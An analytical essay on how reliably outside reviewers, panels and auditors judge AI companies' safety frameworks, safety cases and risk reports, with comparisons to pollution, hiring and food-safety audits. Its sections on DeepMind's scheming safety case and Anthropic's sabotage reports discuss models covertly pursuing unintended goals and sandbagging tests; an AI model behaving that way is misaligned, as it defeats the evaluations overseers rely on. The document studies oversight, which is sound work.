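In December, the Index gave the two companies different letters in six of the ten possible pairs among the five companies, and SaferAI put five of those six pairs in the same order. The exception was Google DeepMind and Meta. In July, when the Index gave all five companies different grades, the orders matched in nine of the ten pairs, with the same exception. Two random rankings of five companies would agree on at least nine pairs only about 4% of the time. However, some companies had revised their frameworks by July, and Anthropic had released a new version of its policy in February 2026.

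The Index and SaferAI agree more on the order of the companies than on the gaps between them. In December the Index put Google DeepMind in the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, a full letter above Meta. SaferAI gave it 20%, far behind those two and almost level with Meta. Readers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Google DeepMind's framework was among the best, depending on which rating they used.

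Stelling and colleagues say their ranking differs because they focused on explicit commitments. Meta described its threat scenarios and monitoring plans in more detail, while Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI scores such phrases lower than firm promises. The Index's reviewers may have been less strict about wording or given more weight to other parts of the framework. If the institute had also collected each reviewer's grades for each indicator, those grades might show which explanation is right.

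Even the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated panels would be. The gradings share criteria and some evidence, so both panels could overlook the same weakness. The field is also small. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a third rating called AI Lab Watch, supplied the Index's tracking of technical safety research and had earlier co-written a review that graded companies in 2023.

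### Earlier gradings and what they released

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, was an early attempt to make scores open to challenge. It compared the safety policies of six companies with 42 practices that the British government had recommended just before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. Fifteen researchers in fields such as AI safety, regulation and forecasting took part. A company got 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it didn't, for a maximum of 84.

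Anthropic got 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. One point is worth about 1.2 percentage points, so OpenAI was one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft and would have tied with them if the scorers had changed one of its "maybe" answers to a "yes".

The organisers put the scoring spreadsheet online and invited readers to enter their own scores and see how the totals changed. Readers can therefore test whether scoring a few practices differently would change a ranking, which the Index does not allow. The spreadsheet doesn't by itself show how often the 15 scorers agreed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues state that at least two people "independently assigned and checked" each score. A kappa could be calculated from their first answers if two people scored every practice separately, but not if one person scored it and another checked it. The article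 gives only the totals and no figure for agreement.

Meta's low score was also an earlier example of what Mistral complained about. Meta, which released open models at the time, lost most of its points on securing its models and preventing misuse. The government acknowledged in its document that developers of open models can't use many of the methods it recommended.

In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks, with seven criteria, 21 indicators and grades from A to F. They suggested applying it through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then grade again. The first round would produce the independent grades needed to study agreement between experts, if the organisers kept and published them. SaferAI later used much more detailed criteria, but only one person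 gave the initial score for each.

The Future of Life Institute may already have the data for a first estimate. It could publish the number of reviewers and the standard deviation of their grades for each company and domain without attributing a grade to anyone. That would replace the assumed 0.7 with a measured figure. Measuring how severely each reviewer grades requires knowing which grades came from the same person, and with only seven named reviewers, readers might identify individuals from the domains they graded. The institute could avoid this by calculating the coefficients itself and publishing only the results.

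## Outside reviews of safety cases and company risk reports

Reviewing a safety case can take months, so usually only one small team does it. The team's review can show which evidence the reviewers trusted, which assumptions they rejected and where they disagreed with the company. Measuring how often reviewers agree would require at least two independent judgements of the same document, and preferably of many documents.

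Two reviews from 2026 give the most detail. In one, six outsiders found serious gaps in a Google DeepMind safety case. The other was by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR agreed with Anthropic that one of Anthropic's models posed very little risk of a particular kind, but did not think the company's evidence established this.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, citing poor results on tests of both.

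*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed the safety case. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work in total. The team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some members had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

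The team first studied Assurance 2.0, a common method that divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then search for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a claim if justified. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down their initial doubts and whether they thought the case was complete. The team then divided up the work. Two people checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work, and two weighed the test results. The team also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

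Only the independent first readings could measure reliability. According to the appendix, many of the concerns in the final review had already appeared in the team's pooled first notes. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems straight away. But the appendix doesn't record how many members raised each concern independently, so all six may have found the same problems or each may have found different ones.

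How many reviewers a safety case needs depends on how likely each one is to notice a given flaw. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. Three reviewers would find it 49% of the time, and six would find it 74% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, six would find it 98% of the time. Extra reviewers make the list of problems longer, since a flaw is listed even if only one person sees it, whereas on a panel that averages scores they make the average more stable. If the team published its six initial lists, readers could use the overlap to estimate how many flaws a seventh reviewer might add.

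The six do seem to have agreed that the safety case was incomplete, but this is weak evidence that other experts would say the same. They had all studied the same method the week before, and under it a completed safety case has no unresolved defeaters. Google DeepMind had listed several unresolved defeaters in its own paper, so anyone who applied the rule would have called the case incomplete.

The team didn't have time to follow up all of its initial doubts. At the end of the project, it compared its first notes with the finished analysis and found a few significant points that nobody had developed. One was that the safety case addresses whether the model can scheme, not whether it tends to. Another was that it treats this ability as all or nothing, although a model could have it in part.

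### Where the reviewers and the company parted

Many of the reviewers' concerns were about what exactly Google DeepMind was claiming. In the diagram of its argument, the company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned (had goals that differed from its developer's), but in the text, the company usually limited this claim to harm through scheming. The company didn't define severe harm or specify whether the claim also covered the tools and memory the model might use. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

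The reviewers had to fill these gaps themselves, and their choices affected what they found. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They then looked for counterexamples to the company's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. One was a faulty 2024 CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The other was a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, which is less than half the reviewers' threshold for losses.

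The CrowdStrike outage does meet the definition, and the update got past the usual checks without anyone needing to hide it. This makes it a strong counterexample to the broad claim in the diagram. It is a weaker one to the argument in the text, because the outage was an accident and the text is about an AI that deliberately hides what it is doing. Two reviewers who agree on every fact about the outage could still disagree about how much it damages the safety case, depending on which wording they hold the company to.

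The reviewers' criticism of the tests depends less on wording. Google DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but 9 were variations on the same task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model that fails one of the nine for a reason unrelated to situational awareness will probably fail the others too, just as panel members who share errors tend to be wrong together. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's claim. The reviewers also objected that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

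The two members who weighed this evidence concluded that it gave moderate support to the claim that the model does poorly on tasks like these, but only weak support to the claim that the model lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. They didn't put numbers on these judgements because the probabilities they needed were too subjective. With only one pair, it is impossible to tell whether another pair would have chosen different labels.

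The other counter-cases concerned human oversight and the company itself. The reviewers argued that overseeing AI is harder than overseeing employees, because AI systems work faster and produce more than people can check. They also argued that tests of a model can't justify releasing it without evidence about the company, such as how it controls changes to the model and who can stop a release.

Yet the two sides agreed about many of the weaknesses. The reviewers list 20 defeaters and say Google DeepMind had already noted 10 of them. They had read the company's list before making their own, so this overlap doesn't measure reliability. It does show that much of the disagreement was about what to conclude from known weaknesses. Google DeepMind considered its defeaters important but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers held that nobody should accept these risks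 until the company had estimated them and explained why they were tolerable.

The verdict also depended on the standard the reviewers chose. They judged the safety case as support for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or had meant it as exploratory research. Each reviewer separately considered why the company had published it, and their combined list had at least 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. The reviewers found no log of hazards or numerical risk target, which a deployment decision might well require but few people would expect in a research paper.

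The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards their own argument. This is a good way to find flaws, but it makes the review severe by design. The same team might have found as many gaps in any other company's safety case, and its members acknowledge that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field. The review is also not fully independent of other ratings of Google DeepMind, because Henry Papadatos, who helped to conceive it, co-wrote SaferAI's assessment of company safety frameworks, in which Google DeepMind scored 20%.

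### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Companies also use panels of their own staff. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, a threshold it calls AI R&D-4. Crossing it would commit Anthropic to arguing that it had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

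In the past, a model's failure on automated tests was enough to rule out that it had reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 did too well on the tests for that. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.6124, and a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that accompanied the model's release, therefore bases the decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

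Anthropic asked 16 respondents whether the model, with better tooling and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own), could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. An answer counted as yes only if the respondent thought this was more than 50% likely. Five initially gave answers that implied yes. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

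| | First answers | Anthropic's count after follow-up | METR's corrected count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Likely with improvements | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines a risk report that Anthropic also published in February. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five people had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a no.

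Anthropic had a good reason to ask some of these people again, because several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But it contacted only people whose answers suggested danger, so the count of five could only fall. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Asking a few of them again as well would have made the correction fairer.

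The follow-up also accidentally tested reliability. Four of the five people who answered twice gave a different answer the second time, and the fifth never settled the matter. Some people who thought the model fell short might have changed their answers too. The question was evidently hard to interpret, so even the 11 who said "unlikely" may have had different thresholds in mind.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. If they had been chosen at random, their first answers would be consistent with 14% to 56% of Anthropic's technical staff thinking that the model met the threshold or soon would. Even a true result of 0 out of 16 would be consistent with up to about 17% thinking so.

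The sample wasn't random, however. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, and this one deliberately included other staff. Their median estimate was that the model made them 100% more productive. Individual answers ranged from 30% to 700%, and Anthropic notes that the estimates were more modest than in earlier surveys. Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and wants to survey a wider range of staff.

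### What share of yes answers should count

Anthropic said it would expect a model that had crossed the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all parts of the company, but it did not set in advance a number of yes answers that would decide the question. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, and its chief executive used the survey as one input to their joint judgement. An internal team had also criticised the underlying capability report. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but described the situation as a "gray zone".

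The company had used a firmer rule for its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. That model would pass if most of the surveyed staff thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a model could easily satisfy this rule and still be over the threshold. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

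Greenblatt's objection makes sense because a few people could be right even though most of their colleagues disagree. They may have tried the model on work that the others never gave it. But a strict rule would let one or two people who misunderstood the question delay a decision. He also wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions and make sure that staff had used the model for at least a week or two, which would make such mistakes less likely.

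Whether Opus 4.6 passes depends on the rule used. Under the old majority rule, it would have passed on the first answers alone, because 11 of 16 staff thought replacement unlikely. By Greenblatt's standard, those answers would have been a warning, since 5 out of 16 is 31%. There is no warning only if Anthropic was right to reclassify all five answers. In its next system card, Anthropic dropped the numerical rule rather than lowering the threshold, which left outsiders with nothing to check the decision against.

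By August 2026, Anthropic had also said in a new risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Here staff and managers have to judge a matter of degree, which is probably easier to track over time than a yes-or-no question about replacing a person. But someone still has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI.

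### How METR could reject the evidence and accept the conclusion

METR published two versions of its review, one of the risk report as Anthropic had written it and one that allowed for corrections METR expected the company to make. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objects mainly to the options that staff could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 people could have put the chance at 40% and the result would still have been 0 of 16. Unanimous agreement on this question therefore does not show that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

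METR also thought the wording might have influenced the answers. Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the survey's title and told staff in the introduction that their responses would be one of the main inputs to the decision. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR called this framing, the small sample and the selective follow-up minor issues. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations with them.

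METR was more worried about whether staff can judge AI's effects at all. Its randomised experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity made it doubt that people answer such questions accurately. If staff share a tendency to misjudge these effects, surveying more of them would not help.

METR raised two further objections to Anthropic's reasoning. First, Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for dangerous research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, and had not examined the point closely because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons. Second, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation but was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It argued that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing researchers entirely, for instance by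 running all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It reached that conclusion with evidence from outside the report. METR's review is unusually useful because it gives the same reviewers' opinion of the same claim for different sets of evidence:

| Evidence | METR's view of the claim that the risk was very low |
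|---|---|
| The risk report alone | Would likely disagree |
| The report, private documents and correspondence with Anthropic | Risk looks lower, but not enough to call it very low |
| All of this, METR's own tests and months of public use | Agree |

METR judged the survey and reasoned about risk in the same way in every row. If three organisations had each seen only one of these sets of evidence, they would have published different verdicts, and readers might have thought that the experts were unreliable or had different values.

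Reviewers can reach different conclusions even when they agree about all the evidence they share, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three reviewers each start with a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and all interpret evidence in the same way. There are three independent pieces of evidence. The company's survey result is twice as likely if the model lacks the ability, the contents of some private documents are three times as likely, and months of public use without any sign of the ability are ten times as likely. A reviewer who has seen only the survey would put the chance at 5.3%. One who has also seen the private documents would put it at 1.8%, and one who has seen all three pieces would put it at 0.2%. If "very low" means below 1%, only the last reviewer agrees with the company.

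Outside evidence can change how serious a flaw appears. METR labels an issue "critical" if it would make METR significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion, and "significant" if it creates real uncertainty without changing the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in this report. But it added that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answer was not good enough. The faults in the survey would have been the same. Two reviewers' counts of critical issues can therefore differ partly because the reviewers had different outside evidence.

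When Anthropic released the model in February, it did not have evidence from the months of public use that followed. METR's later agreement suggests that the company's conclusion was correct, but not that the company had enough evidence for it at the time. Similarly, Greenblatt thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but he would have been much less sure if he had read only the system card.

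Nobody can separate the effects of evidence and standards as clearly for Google DeepMind's safety case. The reviewers had no access to a system description, hazard log or details of oversight, and they don't know whether the company has them. They write that with closer contact with the company, they could have quickly rejected the safety case and asked for the missing documents before continuing. That might have resolved some of their objections within weeks. Other objections would have remained however many documents they saw, such as the claim that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for such a serious risk.

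### Two reviews of the same report

The closest thing to a duplicate review began in 2025, when Anthropic published a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which announced the results, described the risk that the company's models would act on misaligned goals and contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released two reviews of the report at the same time, one by an internal team and one by METR. METR agreed with the company's assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had shown METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the hidden passages mattered.

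In 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use since the model's release. METR has now accepted the company's overall conclusion in all three reviews, but they involve one reviewer, one company and a series of similar models, all of which METR judged to be low-risk. The reviews don't show whether METR would notice that a model was dangerous, or how often it would object.

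The internal team and METR weren't independent raters either. METR's private evidence for the 2026 sabotage review included a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and METR also received an internal review for the review of automated research. This probably helped METR find weak points faster, but an outsider who has read an insider's conclusions may stay close to them, a risk that the separate NeurIPS committees avoided.

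Company documents can also change while reviewers are reading them. METR published two reviews of the 2026 sabotage report, one of the report as it stood on 11 February and one of a new version it received on 3 March. The reviews of the section on automated research differ by one significant issue and one minor issue. The significant issue was the miscounted survey answer, which METR removed from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anyone comparing two reviewers therefore needs to check that both read the same version. Otherwise, if the company fixes a mistake between the reviews, the second reviewer will look more lenient.

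Control over publication could distort the record further. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the section on automated research, though the review was published without redactions. If companies used such vetoes to block unfavourable reviews, the published ones would agree with the companies more often than reviewers do. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a blocked review would have been hard to hide. METR intends to move towards agreements that let a company redact only sensitive information.

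Another METR project, begun in February 2026, had terms closer to this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's summary, the companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also states that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they at least know whether they are missing something that affected the result.

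Outside review is still not routine. The blogger Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

A proper paired review would not need much more work than companies and reviewers already do. A company could give its internal team and an outside team the same version of a report and the same private documents, and ask each to record its conclusion and confidence before reading the other's. Each team could also say what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone, as METR did. If the teams disagreed on the public evidence but agreed after seeing everything, the company would know that it needed to publish more. If they still disagreed, it would more likely be because they applied different standards or read the evidence differently.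 One pair of reviews would not give a rate of agreement, but companies now publish these reports often enough that paired reviews over a few years could.

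## Auditors checked by re-inspection and field experiment

Outside frontier AI, second examiners have checked some audits and inspections. City and state officials in New York reviewed the same AI bias audits, and researchers have sent extra inspectors to factories and restaurants. These comparisons help separate disagreement caused by pressure to please a client from disagreement caused by honest differences in judgement.

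### Two reviews of New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use the software. These requirements do not include having a second auditor check the first one's work.

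In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforces this law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

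The Comptroller blamed the gap on the department's methods. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise they lacked. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Both accounts come from firms that advise employers on complying with the law and so have some reason to stress the risk of stricter enforcement.

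The two bodies may also have applied different thresholds. The department can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so it needs evidence that would justify a fine. The Comptroller's staff only had to identify *potential* violations, and they were looking for weaknesses in the department's work. A full investigation might not confirm all 17. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to investigate all the potential violations, so it is still unclear which count was more accurate.

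The counts don't give a rate of agreement either, because one company can have several problems. If the 17 problems were at 17 different companies, including the one the department flagged, the two bodies agreed on only 16 of the 32 companies (kappa about 0.06). If the problems were all at five companies, again including that one, the two bodies agreed on 28 (kappa about 0.30). A table of both verdicts for each company would show the actual rate.

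The department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published audits, so they were not a random sample. Few companies publish these audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit under the law up to November 2024 and found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

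These audits are also much narrower than an audit of a frontier AI company would be. They consist largely of comparing selection rates, yet the two bodies reached very different conclusions about whether companies had complied.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Neither of the New York bodies worked for the companies it was checking, but many auditors do. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and a random half of them had a reformed system with four changes:

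- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees, less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the plant readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
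- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the usual system. The auditors of those plants didn't know this might happen. The table compares the two systems using readings from that final season.

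| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audit readings for airborne particulates just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the usual system, only 7% of auditors' particulate readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of backcheck readings. Many auditors had probably not taken the measurements at all. An auditor could invent a figure slightly below the limit at no cost, and it would suggest compliance without looking suspiciously good.

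The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. More competent auditors can't explain this, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution readings at plants in the reformed system. These firms already knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when the plant no longer controlled their pay.

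This case also shows clearly that auditors can agree without being accurate. Comparing these auditors with one another would have made a failing system look reliable, because two auditors who each pass 93% of plants will give the same verdict on about 87% of them even if their verdicts are unrelated. But the auditors and the backcheckers could have agreed on at most 48% of plants, since the backchecks put only 41% within the limit and the auditors put only 7% over it.

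Some of the gap may reflect real changes in pollution, because plants knew when auditors were coming and could run their filters that day, whereas backcheckers arrived unannounced. But that would not easily explain why so many audit readings fell just below the limit. It also would not easily explain why the gap shrank under the reform, when audits were still scheduled in advance.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could offset higher pay with a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and backchecks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. They have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself.

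Gujarat already had rules that people often propose for auditors elsewhere. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could ban those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules did not prevent the false readings, perhaps because the regulator considered the audits unreliable and barely reviewed them.

The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants in the reformed system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut theirs the most.

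### Food inspectors who saw the same kitchen

Food inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, work for the public health department, so restaurants don't hire or pay them, but they still disagreed often. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes an experiment in which a random half of the county's inspectors took part in peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week with a randomly selected colleague, according to Stanford Law School. They took turns leading the inspection, and each scored the violations independently before comparing notes.

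*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the paired inspectors cited major health code items differently in 60% of inspections, even when they saw identical conditions and agreed about the food risks.

The 60% figure may overstate how much the inspectors disagreed, because a single difference presumably counted as disagreement. If there were 20 major items and inspectors agreed on each one 95.5% of the time, independently of the others, they would match on all 20 in about 40% of inspections. Similarly, two auditors who check dozens of safeguards at an AI company will almost never produce identical reports, so a study of their agreement should count matches for each safeguard and each overall verdict separately.

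Joint visits also leave out some of the variation in ordinary inspections. Both inspectors saw the same kitchen at the same time, and each knew that a colleague was scoring it too. Their scores might differ more if they visited alone on different days.

Studies that Ho cites found large differences in severity among inspectors elsewhere. In New York City, where the health department assigned restaurants to inspectors at random, some inspectors gave an average of 15 violation points and others 50, when 28 was a failing score. A study of 40 inspectors of nuclear reactors found that they detected from under 10% to over 60% of violations. If an inspector who finds 10% and one who finds 60% examine the same reactor, and their chances of noticing a violation are unrelated, they will disagree on 58% of the violations present. When one auditor of an AI company reports a flaw and another doesn't,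 the second may have missed it.

Peer review appeared to make King County's inspectors more consistent. Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff carried out alone during the trial. Inspectors in the peer review group found 17% to 19% more violations than the others. Nobody rechecked those inspections, so the increase could mean that inspectors missed fewer violations or that they applied the code more strictly. The county has since made peer review routine, but Ho and Elias report that substantial differences between inspectors remained.

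The county then had to turn inconsistent inspections into ratings for restaurants to display. Each rating uses the average number of critical violations over four inspections and compares a restaurant only with others in the same ZIP code. Since the department assigns inspectors mainly by ZIP code, a harsh inspector lowers the scores of nearly every restaurant in the comparison, so the ranking stays largely the same. This method wouldn't work for AI companies if each had its own auditor.

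After the county introduced the public ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but a separate team of contractors who observed restaurants without reporting to the owners found no matching improvement in food handling. Inspectors seem to have become reluctant to write up violations that would now appear on a restaurant's window. AI auditors could become lenient for the same reason if a bad result would stop a company from releasing a model, even if the company didn't control their pay.

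### Schedules and the previous visit

An inspector's standards can also change during the day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibáñez and Toffel, 2020) analyses existing inspection records, so it isn't an experiment. Its main finding is that inspectors cite more violations after visiting an establishment that complied poorly or had deteriorated.

An earlier version of the study used 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018). Inspectors cited fewer violations at each successive stop of the day. They also worked faster and cited less when they had to work later than usual. They were stricter after inspecting a bad kitchen, but inspecting an unusually clean one had no apparent effect on the next inspection.

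Inspectors cited only 2.4 violations per visit on average, so one violation more or less changes an average restaurant's count by 42%.

Ibáñez and Toffel estimated that American inspectors would cite about 241,000 more violations a year if fatigue no longer made them less strict and the effect of a bad previous visit were twice as large. The estimate assumes that stricter inspections are more accurate. Tired inspectors probably do miss things, but an inspector annoyed by one restaurant might be unfair to the next. The records can't show which is more common, because nobody re-inspected the kitchens.

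An AI auditor might examine only a few companies a year, so fatigue from several visits in one day is less relevant. The outcome of the previous audit could matter more, because an auditor who has just found serious problems at one developer may examine the next more closely. With so few audits, this effect may never average out. Auditors who have to finish before a model's release date could also rush, like inspectors at the end of a long day.

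### Independent auditors can still disagree

Pressure usually pushes auditors' errors in one direction. Auditors in Gujarat reported too little pollution because that was what their clients wanted. When inspectors disagree honestly, neither is consistently stricter. In King County, an inspector might cite an item that a colleague leaves out at one restaurant, then leave out an item that the colleague cites at the next. A gap that always favours the paying client therefore suggests pressure, though fatigue and missing expertise can also make an auditor find too few problems.

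Leniency and disagreement also need different remedies. Paying AI auditors from a central fund would remove a reason to be lenient, but it might not make them agree. King County's inspectors had no client to please and still disagreed in most inspections. Better definitions and practice might help inspectors agree, but wouldn't have helped in Gujarat, where auditors knew what to measure and many apparently didn't measure it.

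Random assignment would be harder for AI audits. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were certified to do the same work. Few organisations can examine a frontier AI company, and some specialise in a single kind of risk. A random draw among three qualified auditors would still stop a company from picking the most lenient, but the auditors would know they were likely to audit the same company again.

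Linking pay to backchecks would be even riskier. Pollution readings have a right answer, apart from measurement error, so rewarding auditors for matching the backcheck mostly rewards accuracy. But whether a safeguard is adequate is often a matter of judgement, and an auditor paid to match a second auditor would have a reason to guess what that person would conclude, or to give the most conventional answer. Agreement would rise, and unusual but correct objections might disappear. It would make more sense to link pay only to facts that a second auditor can check, such as whether a company ran the tests it described.

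### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine whole companies as well as individual models. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true, then evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. Auditors will probably agree more about the claims than about the practices, since "best practices" leaves more room for judgement.

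The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

- **Level 1** is the peak of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
- **Level 2** involves more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
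- **Level 3** requires auditors to take still less for granted and isn't yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The levels would help readers explain some disagreements. If one audit was at level 1 and another at level 2, the auditors might disagree because they had seen different evidence. Seeing different evidence was enough to change METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report. But two level 2 auditors could still choose different tests and set different standards, since the proposal lets auditors define their own criteria. A higher level means a deeper examination, which may or may not make auditors agree more.

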